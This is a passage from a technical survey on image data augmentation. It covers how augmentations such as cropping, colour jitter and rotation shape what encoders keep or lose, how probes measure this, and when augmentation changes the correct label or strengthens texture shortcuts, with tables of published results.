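Augmentations also often leave a factor partly intact. Suppose that colour is independent of shape in the shape and colour example, and that the copy gets a random colour half the time and keeps the original colour the other half. The colours then agree in 62.5% of pairs, and the views share about 2.45 bits instead of 2. A sufficient encoder must keep some information about colour because colour helps it match the views. Von Kügelgen and colleagues would still classify a factor as style even if it changed only occasionally. Their theorem can exclude such a factor because it assumes that the encoder's output has just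 enough dimensions for the content. When they gave the encoder more dimensions in simulations, it used the extra capacity for style.

Another reason is that the invariance is strongest in the discarded projection head, as the rotation test by Chen and colleagues suggested. They also found that training with a nonlinear head raised the encoder's linear-probe accuracy by more than 10 points over no head, and by 3 points over a linear one. Linear probes were also more than 10 points more accurate on the encoder's output than on the head's. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) argues that a good head should filter out what the contrastive objective doesn't need. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) cites work that finds heads too specialised in augmentation invariance for typical later tasks.

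*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) derives the loss of information geometrically. Let $J$ be the matrix of the head's derivatives, so that a small step $v$ in the encoder's output moves the head's output by $Jv$. If the head is exactly invariant to a continuous augmentation, such as a gradual change of hue, then $Jv=0$ for every direction $v$ in which the augmentation moves the encoder's output. Someone who wanted to classify cats by coat colour could still find colour in the encoder's output, but not in the head's. The derivation explains why the head loses information that the encoder has, but it doesn't prove that the encoder has it. If the encoder stopped responding to colour, discarding the head would not recover the colour information.

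To test the theory, Chaudhry trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and measured the spread of the vectors for rotated copies of an image. The mean squared spread was 21.85 times smaller after the projection head than before it. A linear probe for the ten object classes was 52.27% accurate on the encoder's output and 37.55% accurate on the head's. A small nonlinear network was 43.56% accurate on the head's output, so some of the class information that the linear probe missed was still there.

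The head is less selective than the figure of 21.85 implies, because it shrinks all distances. Distances between rotated copies fell by a factor of 4.76 and distances between classes by a factor of 3.89, so the copies were only 1.22 times closer together relative to the classes. The measurements also varied a good deal between images.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues disagree with this account of what the earlier layer preserves. On Causal3DIdent, they compared the eight output numbers with the layer of 100 numbers before them and concluded that the earlier layer is valuable because it keeps more content, not because it keeps style. When views differed only in hue, for instance, the object's height, which should have counted as content, had an $R^2$ of 0.15 at the output and 0.88 one layer earlier. But their measurements include clear counterexamples to the claim about style. When they rendered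 views with different positions, the spotlight's position had an $R^2$ of 0.00 at the output and 0.59 one layer earlier. The earlier layer seems to keep more of both content and style.

Keeping more information in the encoder is a disadvantage when the invariance is valid. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) describes an experiment on handwritten digits whose colour depended on the source, or domain, of the image. With a projection head, the encoder's output contained more information about the domain, and digit accuracy was lower on both familiar and unfamiliar domains. The paper suggests that the head learned the invariance instead of the encoder, so the invariance was lost when the head was discarded. It cautions that the result may not hold for real images, where domains differ in more complicated ways. Finding out how much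 an encoder has lost therefore requires measurements on real tasks. Invariance built into a network's architecture is stricter, because it holds exactly from the start of training.

### Separating the factors that survive

Even when training preserves the content, the theorem guarantees recovering it only up to an invertible function, so the encoder may mix the content's factors together. For example, if the content is an object's horizontal and vertical position, one encoder might output the two positions and another their sum and difference. Both outputs contain the same information, and ordinary augmentations give no reason to prefer either. In *Variance Fingerprints* (October 2026), Smith designs augmentations that give a reason to prefer one over the other.

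The method does not hold content fixed. It makes each content factor fluctuate around a stable average for each image, and records how strong the fluctuations are meant to be. For image $i$ with recorded strengths $s_i$, the variance of factor $\alpha_j$ across views follows

$$\log \operatorname{Var}(\alpha_j \mid i) = b_{0j} + b_j\cdot s_i.$$

The vector $b_j$ distinguishes its factor from the others. Suppose there is one strength $s$, and the two positions fluctuate independently with variances $e^{s}$ and $e^{2s}$. At $s=0$ both variances are 1, so their sum and difference are also uncorrelated. At $s=1$ the variances are 2.72 and 7.39, and the sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, have a covariance of $(2.72-7.39)/2\approx-2.3$. A learner that requires uncorrelated fluctuations at every strength can therefore reject the sum and difference.

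Smith proves that factors with different fingerprints can be identified individually, except for their order, scale and zero point, while factors with the same fingerprint may remain mixed. The proof assumes that the fluctuations are Gaussian and independent, that the images determine the factors, and that the averages and strengths vary enough across images.

Smith tested this on dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white shapes, with augmentations that changed horizontal position, vertical position and size. The learner received the recorded strengths but had to learn which augmentation affected which output. The average correlation between each factor and its matching output was 0.837 when all images had the same strengths and 0.932 when the strengths varied moderately. The $R^2$ for predicting the factors from the whole representation fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85, so the improvement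 came from separating information that was already there. With the widest variation in strength, the correlation dropped to 0.579 and the $R^2$ to 0.39. The shifts were also much larger in that condition, so it is unclear whether their size or the wider variation caused the failure.

Position and size change between views here, so they would count as style under von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition. The encoder can keep them because its training objective uses their averages to tell images apart. Ordinary alignment would push it to discard them. But a designer has to know which factors to preserve and have an augmentation that targets each one. Smith did not test the method on natural images or check whether the augmentations introduced new shortcuts.

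## Which later tasks suffer from the standard image augmentations?

Most methods for training image encoders without labels use the same augmentations: random resized crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter (random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue), greyscale conversion, and blur. As expected, experiments mostly show that these augmentations harm tasks that depend on colour or on exact positions in the picture. The drop in performance varies a great deal, however, and the augmentations do not explain all of it.

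### Three encoders that differ only in augmentation

In a key early experiment, Ericsson and Gouk (2021, *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*) trained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with MoCo-v2. The Default encoder used all five augmentations, the Spatial encoder used only crops and flips, and the Appearance encoder used only colour jitter, greyscale and blur. Training was otherwise identical.

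To measure invariance, they compared the representation of an image $x$ with that of a transformed copy $t(x)$. They first subtracted the average representation $\bar f$ and applied a matrix $G$ that makes the entries uncorrelated and equally variable, so that a few large entries could not dominate the result:

$$z(x) = G\,(f(x)-\bar f), \qquad \text{similarity} = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{z(x)\cdot z(t(x))}{\|z(x)\|\,\|z(t(x))\|}.$$

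The similarity is 1 if the encoder is completely invariant and about 0 if the copy resembles the original no more than an unrelated image does. It is an average over 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for transformations such as rotation, over 256 random versions of each.

| Transformation | Default | Spatial | Appearance | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of hue | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
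| Greyscale | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Rotation | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Resized crop | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Of the three encoders, the Spatial encoder was the most invariant to spatial changes and the Appearance encoder was the most invariant to changes in appearance. The invariance also spread to related transformations. None of the encoders was trained with rotation, but the Spatial encoder was far less sensitive to it than the Appearance encoder. The Spatial encoder was more sensitive to hue than an untrained network, presumably because colour survives cropping and flipping and so helps to match views. The values for crops are low partly because the test was harder, with crops as small as a quarter of the image's width and height.

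The invariances carried over to real changes in a scene. For objects photographed from different angles, similarity was 0.88 for the Spatial encoder and 0.64 for the Appearance encoder. For textures under lamps of different colours, it was 0.78 for the Spatial encoder and 0.99 for the Appearance encoder. Unexpectedly, the Spatial encoder was also more invariant when a spotlight moved around an object in dim light, at 0.90 against 0.79. Ericsson and Gouk point out that the spotlight lights only part of the object at a time, which effectively masks the rest.

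They also tried to recover known factors from the representations of Causal3DIdent, the rendered scenes that von Kügelgen and colleagues built. The table gives the $R^2$ of a nonlinear regression, averaged over the three axes for rotation and position. "Joined" means they placed the encoders' vectors end to end.

| Encoder | Object colour | Spotlight colour | Background colour | Object rotation | Object position |
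|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Appearance | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Spatial and Appearance joined | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| All three joined | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Colour augmentation removed much more information than spatial augmentation did. The spotlight's colour was nearly unrecoverable from the Appearance encoder, while the Spatial encoder still gave a fair estimate of rotation and a good one of position. Even so, object colour was far easier to recover than in von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiment with colour distortion, where its $R^2$ was 0.10. Their encoder output only eight numbers, whereas a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 and is taken from before the projection head.

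### Flowers, faces and body poses

Ericsson and Gouk then fitted linear probes for six tasks. Three involve recognizing ten kinds of object in small pictures (CIFAR-10), a wider range of objects (Caltech101) and flower species (Flowers). The other three involve predicting the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes (300W and CelebA), and of body joints (Leeds Sports Pose). The table gives accuracy for recognition and $R^2$ for positions.

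| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | Caltech101 | Flowers | 300W | CelebA | Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55% | 25% | 21% | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Trained with labels | 98% | 90% | 86% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Default | 96% | 87% | 83% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Spatial | 92% | 65% | 74% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 84% | 57% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Spatial and Appearance joined | 95% | 74% | 68% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
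| All three joined | 95% | 86% | 81% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Three Default encoders joined | 96% | 87% | 83% | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| One Default encoder, three times as wide | 96% | 88% | 82% | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

No single set of augmentations suited both flowers and the 300W landmarks. The Appearance encoder was the best of all on the landmarks, but no better than an untrained network on flowers. The Spatial encoder was worse than an untrained network on the landmarks.

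Colour invariance cannot be the main reason the Appearance encoder failed on flowers, because the Default encoder was also almost invariant to hue and still recognised 83% of them. Training without crops seems to have made the Appearance encoder's features weaker in general, since its accuracy on Caltech101 was also 30 points lower than the Default encoder's.

The evidence that the default augmentations harm spatial tasks comes mostly from 300W, where the Appearance encoder scored 0.68 and the Default encoder scored 0.47. On CelebA, the Appearance encoder led by only 0.02, and on body joints it trailed by an amount that could be due to chance.

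Joining the three encoders gave the best average score, 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the Default encoder. But the joined vector is three times as long, which helps by itself. To control for this, the last two rows of the table compare it with three Default encoders that were trained separately and then joined. These averaged 0.69, and the remaining difference comes entirely from 300W. On the other five tasks, combining different invariances gained about as much as combining three encoders with the same invariances. Combining different invariances does help on 300W, the one task that the default augmentations had clearly harmed, but it requires running three encoders on every image.

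### Isolating colour and rotation

A cleaner test of colour is to vary only the strength of the colour jitter. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, did this with SimSiam, a method that matches views without negatives. As the jitter got stronger, the mutual information between the representation and the image's colour histogram fell, and linear-probe accuracy fell on photographs of flowers and food, where colour is informative.

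Lee and colleagues argue that training with labels loses the same information. A classifier has to give every augmented version of a photograph the same label, which pulls their representations together just as contrastive learning does. When they added an objective that made a supervised ResNet-50 keep information about crops and colour changes, linear-probe accuracy rose on 9 of 11 later tasks, including from 76.1% to 78.2% on flowers and from 53.9% to 55.8% on food. This evidence is indirect, because an additional objective might help for other reasons. The label-trained encoder's poor score on 300W also fits the argument, but training on object labels can lead a network to discard pose even without augmentation.

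Xiao and colleagues varied the experiment in which random rotation during training had removed much of the orientation information. They gave both views of an image the same random rotation, so the encoder no longer had to match views at different angles. This recovered only about an eighth of the lost probe accuracy. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on pictures in every orientation, which makes an upside-down photograph look as normal to the encoder as an upright one. If so, coordinating the two views won't always prevent the loss.

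Xiao and colleagues also measured which tasks benefit from which information. They trained an encoder with one set of features invariant to changes of colour, rotation and texture, and three other sets that each retain information about one of these. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on different combinations of these sets. The species come from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and the corrupted images have added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage.

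| Features | 100 ImageNet categories | 1,010 species | Flowers, 10 examples each | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant to all three | 78.5% | 38.5% | 77.6% | 48.0% |
| With colour | 79.7% | 42.9% | 79.5% | 47.1% |
| With rotation | 81.5% | 41.4% | 80.0% | 52.6% |
| With texture | 80.3% | 43.0% | 80.5% | 44.1% |
| With all three | 82.2% | 45.9% | 81.9% | 48.0% |

Colour and texture helped most with identifying species. Texture also helped with undamaged ImageNet pictures, but it lowered the score on corrupted ones by 3.9 points. Texture was a shortcut on that test because the classifier relied on detail that the corruption changed. The experiment did not control for the length of the vectors, so some of the gains may come from having more features, but length cannot explain why rotation and texture had opposite effects on corrupted images.

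### Cropping and viewpoint

Cropping is the most important standard augmentation. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) examined what encoders learn from it. Two crops of a photograph show different parts of the same object, as if the rest were hidden. But both crops show the object from the same side, so matching them does little to train an encoder to handle changes of viewpoint.

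Individual entries of the representation were scored for each object class. An entry "fires" on an image if its value passes a threshold, and it scores high if it keeps firing while an object of the given class undergoes a change. The final score averages the ten best entries for each class and has a maximum of 100%.

| Change | Trained with labels | MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Object partly hidden | 80.9% | 84.2% |
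| Different viewpoint | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Different object of the same category | 66.1% | 62.5% |

MoCo-v2 was better only at partly hidden objects. The last row is expected, because contrastive learning pushes different images apart even when they show the same kind of thing.

The viewpoint result depends on how one measures invariance. Ericsson and Gouk used the same collection of objects on a turntable and found the opposite order, with a similarity of 0.77 for their Default MoCo-v2 encoder and 0.64 for the encoder trained with labels. They compared whole vectors, whereas Purushwalkam and Gupta selected the steadiest entries. Both results can be right if training with labels produces some entries that hardly change with viewpoint and many that do. A linear probe can pick out the steady entries, but a nearest-neighbour search uses the whole vector.

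Cropping can also teach an invalid invariance. In a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a sofa and another a refrigerator, and training pulls their representations together. That would harm any task that requires distinguishing furniture from appliances. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute the success of cropping largely to ImageNet, where most photographs show one central object, so two crops usually both contain part of it.

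### Why ImageNet accuracy does not show the loss

Designers chose the standard augmentations, including the strength of SimCLR's colour distortion, mainly by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet's labels are object categories, and a teapot is still a teapot after cropping, flipping or recolouring. Wang and colleagues proved that a minimal representation loses the information $I(v_1;T\mid v_2)$ about a task $T$. This term is close to zero when $T$ is the object's category, but it can be large when $T$ is the object's colour or pose. An encoder can therefore lose much of the colour or pose information while its ImageNet score stays the same or improves.

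Choosing an encoder by its ImageNet accuracy can mean rejecting one that does better on a later task. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, an encoder that kept information about colour and rotation was more accurate than ordinary MoCo on species (44.0% against 36.2%) but less accurate on the 100 ImageNet categories (79.2% against 81.0%). Ericsson and Gouk found a similar pattern in four other encoders. BYOL, SwAV, Barlow Twins and DINO all beat the Spatial and Appearance encoders at recognition but were worse than Default MoCo-v2 at locating landmarks and joints.

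In June 2026, Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proved a more general result. Even a complete record of a classifier's predictions does not determine whether its representation is invariant. Let $h(x)$ be the representation and $c$ the last layer, so that the prediction is $c(h(x))$. Now append any other information $q(x)$ and let the last layer ignore it:

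$$h^q(x) = (h(x),\,q(x)), \qquad c^q(u,v) = c(u).$$

Adding $q$ leaves every prediction the same, but if $q$ varies with colour, the new representation is sensitive to colour even if the old one was not. Conversely, deleting $q$ can remove the colour information without changing any prediction.

Sevetlidis trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and appended 128 numbers that encode how an image has been transformed. Sevetlidis measured sensitivity to a transformation $g$ as the average of $\|h(gx)-h(x)\|/\|h(x)\|$.

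| | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that changed | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 93.1% | 76.4% |
| Increase in sensitivity to colour jitter | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Increase in sensitivity to cropping | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Probe accuracy at naming the transformation | 59.5% to 79.1% | 57.3% to 70.3% |

Appending random numbers did not improve the probe. The other changes are unsurprising, because Sevetlidis chose the extra numbers to produce them. The experiment illustrates the proof but does not show how often training produces such pairs. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary practice, Sevetlidis trained networks on Waterbirds with five methods and selected versions with similar average accuracy, between 87.7% and 89.0%. A probe for the background was 82.1% accurate on the representations from one method and 89.3% on those from two others.

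As an exception to the theorem, invariant predictions do imply an invariant representation if the last layer never gives two different representations the same output. But an ordinary last layer reduces hundreds of numbers to a few class scores, so it isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. Finding out what an encoder ignores therefore requires examining the representation itself, usually with a probe.

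### What a failed probe proves

A linear probe for colour can fail even when the representation contains the colour. Suppose one entry stores hue as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, with reds near both ends. A linear classifier can only split this range once, so it cannot separate the reds from the other colours.

Ericsson and Gouk found that a linear probe on the Spatial encoder located facial landmarks in 300W with an $R^2$ of only 0.17, while a nonlinear regression on the same encoder recovered object positions in rendered scenes with an $R^2$ of 0.88. Faces and rendered scenes are very different, so the comparison is loose, but the low score on 300W is not enough to conclude that the encoder had discarded position.

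A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear probe misses, but it needs more training examples, and its failure doesn't prove that the information is absent either. To prove that, one would have to show that inputs which differ in the property always get identical representations, which is almost never true of trained encoders. For someone with a few labelled examples and a linear classifier, information that can't be read out may be as useless as missing information. The difference matters to someone who can retrain the encoder, because retraining may make the information readable again.

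Information can also be readable in one layer but not in another. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) probed each layer of several encoders on problems that require comparing rotated figures. For problems with text, all the encoders contained the necessary information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3, a recent encoder trained without labels, still had it in the final ones. An encoder can also become more invariant without losing usable structure. *SEIS* (2026) measured invariance and equivariance separately and found that training with geometric augmentations such as rotation and scaling could increase both.

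A successful probe needs checking as well, because its accuracy may depend on information other than the property being tested. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained linear probes to name the typical colour of 708 kinds of object, such as yellow for bananas, and tested them on unseen kinds. On colour photographs, a probe on the base-sized version of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, was 77.0% accurate at its best layer. On greyscale copies with evened-out brightness, it was still 43.8% accurate, compared with 14% for always giving the most common answer. Evidently, much of the probe's accuracy could come from information about the kind of object in the picture. Only the accuracy lost when the colour is removed is good evidence that the encoder registers colour.

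### Do current encoders show the same losses?

Current encoders show some of the same losses, but these are harder to attribute to augmentation than the losses in the early experiments, because the encoders researchers compare also differ in training data, size and method.

The clearest examples are tasks that depend on fine photographic detail. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested how well 47 encoders reveal how an image was processed and which camera took it. Encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, revealed the most, and some identified JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Encoders trained on augmented views, including DINOv2 and MoCo-v3, generally revealed the least about processing. In a CLIP encoder, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same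 type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. Ramos and colleagues suggest that CLIP-type encoders retain these traces because their training lacks strong augmentation.

Weather recognition depends on appearance, since rain, fog and snow change how a street looks but not the objects in it. In *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)*, Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one branch for content and another for appearance. The appearance branch reached an F1 score of 97% (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found), compared with 90% for the content branch and 91% for MoCo-v3. The shortfall is modest, and augmentation may not be the main cause, because I-JEPA, which predicts the representation of hidden parts of an image instead of matching augmented views, scored lowest, at 87%. Ouattara and colleagues suggest that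 prediction also favours stable content over fine detail.

DINOv2 still encodes colour even though it trains with colour jitter. In tests by Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, colour probes were more than 30 points more accurate on colour photographs than on greyscale ones. These figures come from each encoder's best layer and may overstate what the final output offers, because accuracy on greyscale images dropped somewhat in DINOv2's last layers. Accuracy on colour photographs rose with model size, from 71.1% for the smallest DINOv2 to 80.6% for the largest.

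Rotation is not among the standard augmentations, and current encoders remain sensitive to it. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared four encoders' representations of images before and after rotation, and similarity fell fastest in DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how rotation affects segmentation, the task of marking out the objects in a picture. A linear probe on DINOv2 scored 0.76 for overlap with the correct regions on upright photographs, but 0.48 on upside-down ones and 0.46 after a quarter turn, even though the researchers turned the features back before applying the probe. This sensitivity preserves useful information about which way is up in street photographs, but it means the encoder lacks a valid invariance for images with no natural top, such as those from a microscope.

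## When does an augmentation change the correct label?

An augmentation can also make a network worse at the task it is being trained to do. In training with labels, every augmented copy of a photograph keeps the original label, whether or not that label still fits. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, give the example of a photograph of a car, where a tight crop may show only a wheel but is still labelled "car". The network therefore trains on similar pictures labelled "car" and "wheel", and learns to classify some wheels as cars.

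The number of pictures the network misclassifies depends on the mix of labels. Suppose training produces 100 close-ups of a wheel with a little bodywork around it, 60 cropped from photographs labelled "car" and 40 from photographs labelled "wheel". A network that can't tell the two sources apart minimises its average loss by giving "car" a probability of 60%. It then predicts "car" for every picture of this kind, including test photographs labelled "wheel".

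Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), give the general condition. Write $f^*(x)$ for the correct label of an image $x$, and $T(x)$ for its augmented copy. If the augmentation changes the correct label of some training image, and the network $f$ nevertheless fits all its augmented training data, then for that image

$$f(T(x)) = f^*(x) \neq f^*(T(x)).$$

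The network gets $T(x)$ wrong because it fits the training data exactly. Large networks don't fit every crop perfectly, so this argument explains how the error arises but not how large it will be.

The standard random resized crop keeps between 8% and 100% of a picture's area, with every share equally likely. Balestriero and colleagues tested six pretrained networks on crops of different sizes. Average accuracy began to fall when less than about 30% of the picture remained, as happens in about a quarter of random resized crops. Some classes were still recognisable from 8%, while others started to lose accuracy at around 50%.

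### Classes that lose accuracy while the average rises

Balestriero and colleagues measured the harm by training ResNet-50s on ImageNet and varying only the smallest crop allowed, from 100% of the picture (no cropping) down to 8%. They averaged results over 20 networks. As the crops got smaller, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

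They also tested the hypothesis that cropping helps for each class separately. With ResNet, they could reject it at 99% confidence for 2.6% of the 1,000 classes, while chance alone should lead to rejection for at most about 1%. The share was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, so by this test the clear losses occurred mostly with ResNet.

Changed labels can't be the only cause of such losses, because Balestriero and colleagues found similar losses when they varied weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that doesn't alter any image. A drop in one class's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that an augmentation has changed that class's labels.

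Kirichenko and colleagues found that the original labels exaggerate the damage. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, although many photographs show several objects or fit several class names. They trained ten ResNet-50s at each of ten crop settings, with the smallest crop between 8% and 99% of the picture, and scored them in two ways. One used the original labels. The other used ReaL, a re-annotation of the test photographs in which several answers can count as correct. For a class $k$ with accuracy $a_k(s)$ when the smallest crop is $s$, they define the harm as

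$$\Delta a_k = \max_s a_k(s) - a_k(8\%).$$

Accuracy fell by more than 4 percentage points for 83 classes when measured with the original labels, but for only 37 when measured with the multi-label annotations, and none of those fell by more than 11. The average loss for the 50 classes with the largest losses on the original labels shrank from about 5 points to 1 with the multi-label annotations. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% on the original labels, but its multi-label accuracy was highest with the strongest cropping.

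Single-label scoring somewhat overstates the harm. Each class has only 50 test photographs, so 4 points is two photographs, and picking the best of ten settings makes some chance variation look like harm. Multi-label scoring can understate the harm because it accepts more than one answer. If a photograph shows a graduate in a gown and a mortarboard, a network that never answered "academic gown" would still be marked correct for answering "mortarboard".

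Kirichenko and colleagues examined the classes most affected by strong cropping to see what kind of mistakes it causes. They excluded animal classes, whose labels are especially unreliable. In the table, label overlap is the share of one class's photographs that also fit the other class.

| Type of confusion | Share | Example | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok | 9% |
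| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Seashore and sandbar | 64% |
| Two names for nearly the same thing | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses | 87% |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow | 0% |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake, but the other types of confusion can be real errors. "Academic gown" belongs to the second type. Strong cropping raised the share of gowns that the networks classified as "mortarboard" by 18.4 percentage points. This looks like the car and wheel problem again, since a crop from a photograph labelled "mortarboard" may show only the gown.

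Like cropping, RandAugment can reduce accuracy on some classes. It applies random colour and geometric changes, which raised a vision transformer's average accuracy by about half a point but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points.

### Which class needs weaker augmentation?

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping harmed, accuracy on those classes still fell as it had before. They suggested that cropping most of the data gives the network a general bias, which also affects the uncropped classes.

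Kirichenko and colleagues think the remedy targeted the wrong classes. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 close-ups came from car photographs and 40 from wheel photographs. If a designer stops cropping the wheel photographs, those photographs might supply only 10 close-ups, which raises the share labelled "car" from 60% to 86%. If the designer instead crops the car photographs less, so that they supply only 15 close-ups, the share labelled "car" falls to 27% and the network predicts "wheel".

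So Kirichenko and colleagues look for the classes that absorb other classes' images. For each class $l$ they count the false positives $FP_l(s)$, which are images of other classes that the network assigns to $l$, and the false negatives $FN_l(s)$, which are images of $l$ that it misses. They select the classes whose false positives grew most under strong cropping and set the smallest crop for each to

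$$s_l^* = \arg\min_s\,[FP_l(s) + FN_l(s)].$$

The second term is there because cars also benefit from cropping, and the network would miss more of them without any cropping. All other classes keep the standard 8%. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy on the original labels.

| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (at least 8%) for all | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
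| Mild (at least 60%) for all | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for 50 absorbing classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Exempting the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points compared with standard cropping. Adjusting the absorbing classes raised it by 2.4 points (2.5% in Kirichenko and colleagues' summary) and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1. That gain is a little under half of what mild cropping for all classes would recover, but with a much smaller loss of average accuracy. With a vision transformer, adjusting just ten classes gained 3.2 points.

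The gain might be smaller on new photographs, because the researchers seem to have chosen the classes and crop sizes using the same photographs on which they measured accuracy. The method also has to be used from the start of training. When they continued training a network that had used standard cropping, this time for five epochs with the adjusted crops, accuracy on the harmed classes fell to 53.4%.

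### Text and medical images

In text, a single word can change the label. *CoBA* (2025), a method for generating training text, deliberately turns "Overall, it is not great" into "Overall, it is great" in a film review to produce an example with the opposite sentiment. Random word deletion, a common text augmentation, can make the same edit by accident and keep the label "negative". If it deletes each word with a probability of 10%, it removes "not" from about a tenth of the copies.

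Designers can block the edits that most obviously change the label. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (2024) bars its augmentations from adding or deleting "no" and "not". Designers can also re-estimate the label after the edit. *Auto-GDA* (2024) produces training data for checking whether evidence supports a claim. Deleting a sentence from the claim can change the correct label, even though the claim then asserts less, because the remaining text may depend on the deleted sentence for context. Auto-GDA therefore estimates how likely the original claim is to support the edited one, and combines this with its estimate of how likely the evidence is to support the original claim.

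More careful augmentation of whole documents seems to cause few label errors. In *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing* (2026), the label for a summarisation task is a sentence selected from the document. The researchers inspected 100 augmented Chinese documents and judged the sentence still a valid summary in 96 of them. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could plausibly be between 2% and 10%. The criterion was also lenient, because the sentence only had to capture the main topic or "an important aspect" of the new document.

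In mammograms, augmentations that work separately can fail in combination. In *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks to tell malignant from benign tumours, using a small part of a collection of 1,506 images. Working with radiology experts, they left out brightness changes, which are harmless in most photographs but could change a mammogram's correct label. They then added an operation that cuts out a tumour, moves or rotates it, and blends it into an image of benign tissue.

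| Augmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| Standard changes, combined at random | 59.3% |
| Standard changes and tumour transplants, combined at random | 53.7% |
| Standard changes and tumour transplants, in learned sequences | 62.7% |

Both classes were equally common, so 53.7% is barely better than guessing. Ratner and colleagues attribute this poor result to combining the transplants with operations such as zooming and rotation. To fix this, they train one network to propose sequences of operations and another to distinguish the resulting images from real ones. The first network learns to avoid sequences whose images the second can detect.

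Checking augmented images for realism needs no labels, but it assumes that a bad augmentation makes an image unrealistic and rarely turns it into a convincing member of another class. Cropping a photograph of a car to a wheel violates that assumption. The crop looks like a real photograph of a wheel, so a network that only checks for realism would accept it.

### When augmentation strengthens a shortcut

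Cropping can also remove the core feature and leave a shortcut behind. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that random cropping removes shape in this way, because a crop often shows only part of an object's outline, while almost any crop still shows its texture. They used pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

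A ResNet-50 trained with random crops had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 28.4% for one trained with central crops. Random crops also lowered shape bias in the other three networks tested, while changes to a picture's appearance raised it. In the next table, each row adds to the training of the row above, and "sketches" is accuracy on the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches |
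|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Plus colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Plus a smallest crop of 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Plus stronger augmentation and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Texture is a useful feature on ordinary photographs but a shortcut on the sketches, which have little of it. Most of the improvement on sketches came from colour distortion, blur and noise, which lowered the ImageNet score by less than a point. Excluding small crops raised the shape bias by another 12.6 points but the sketch score by only 1.1, so a higher shape bias doesn't reliably improve results on shifted data.

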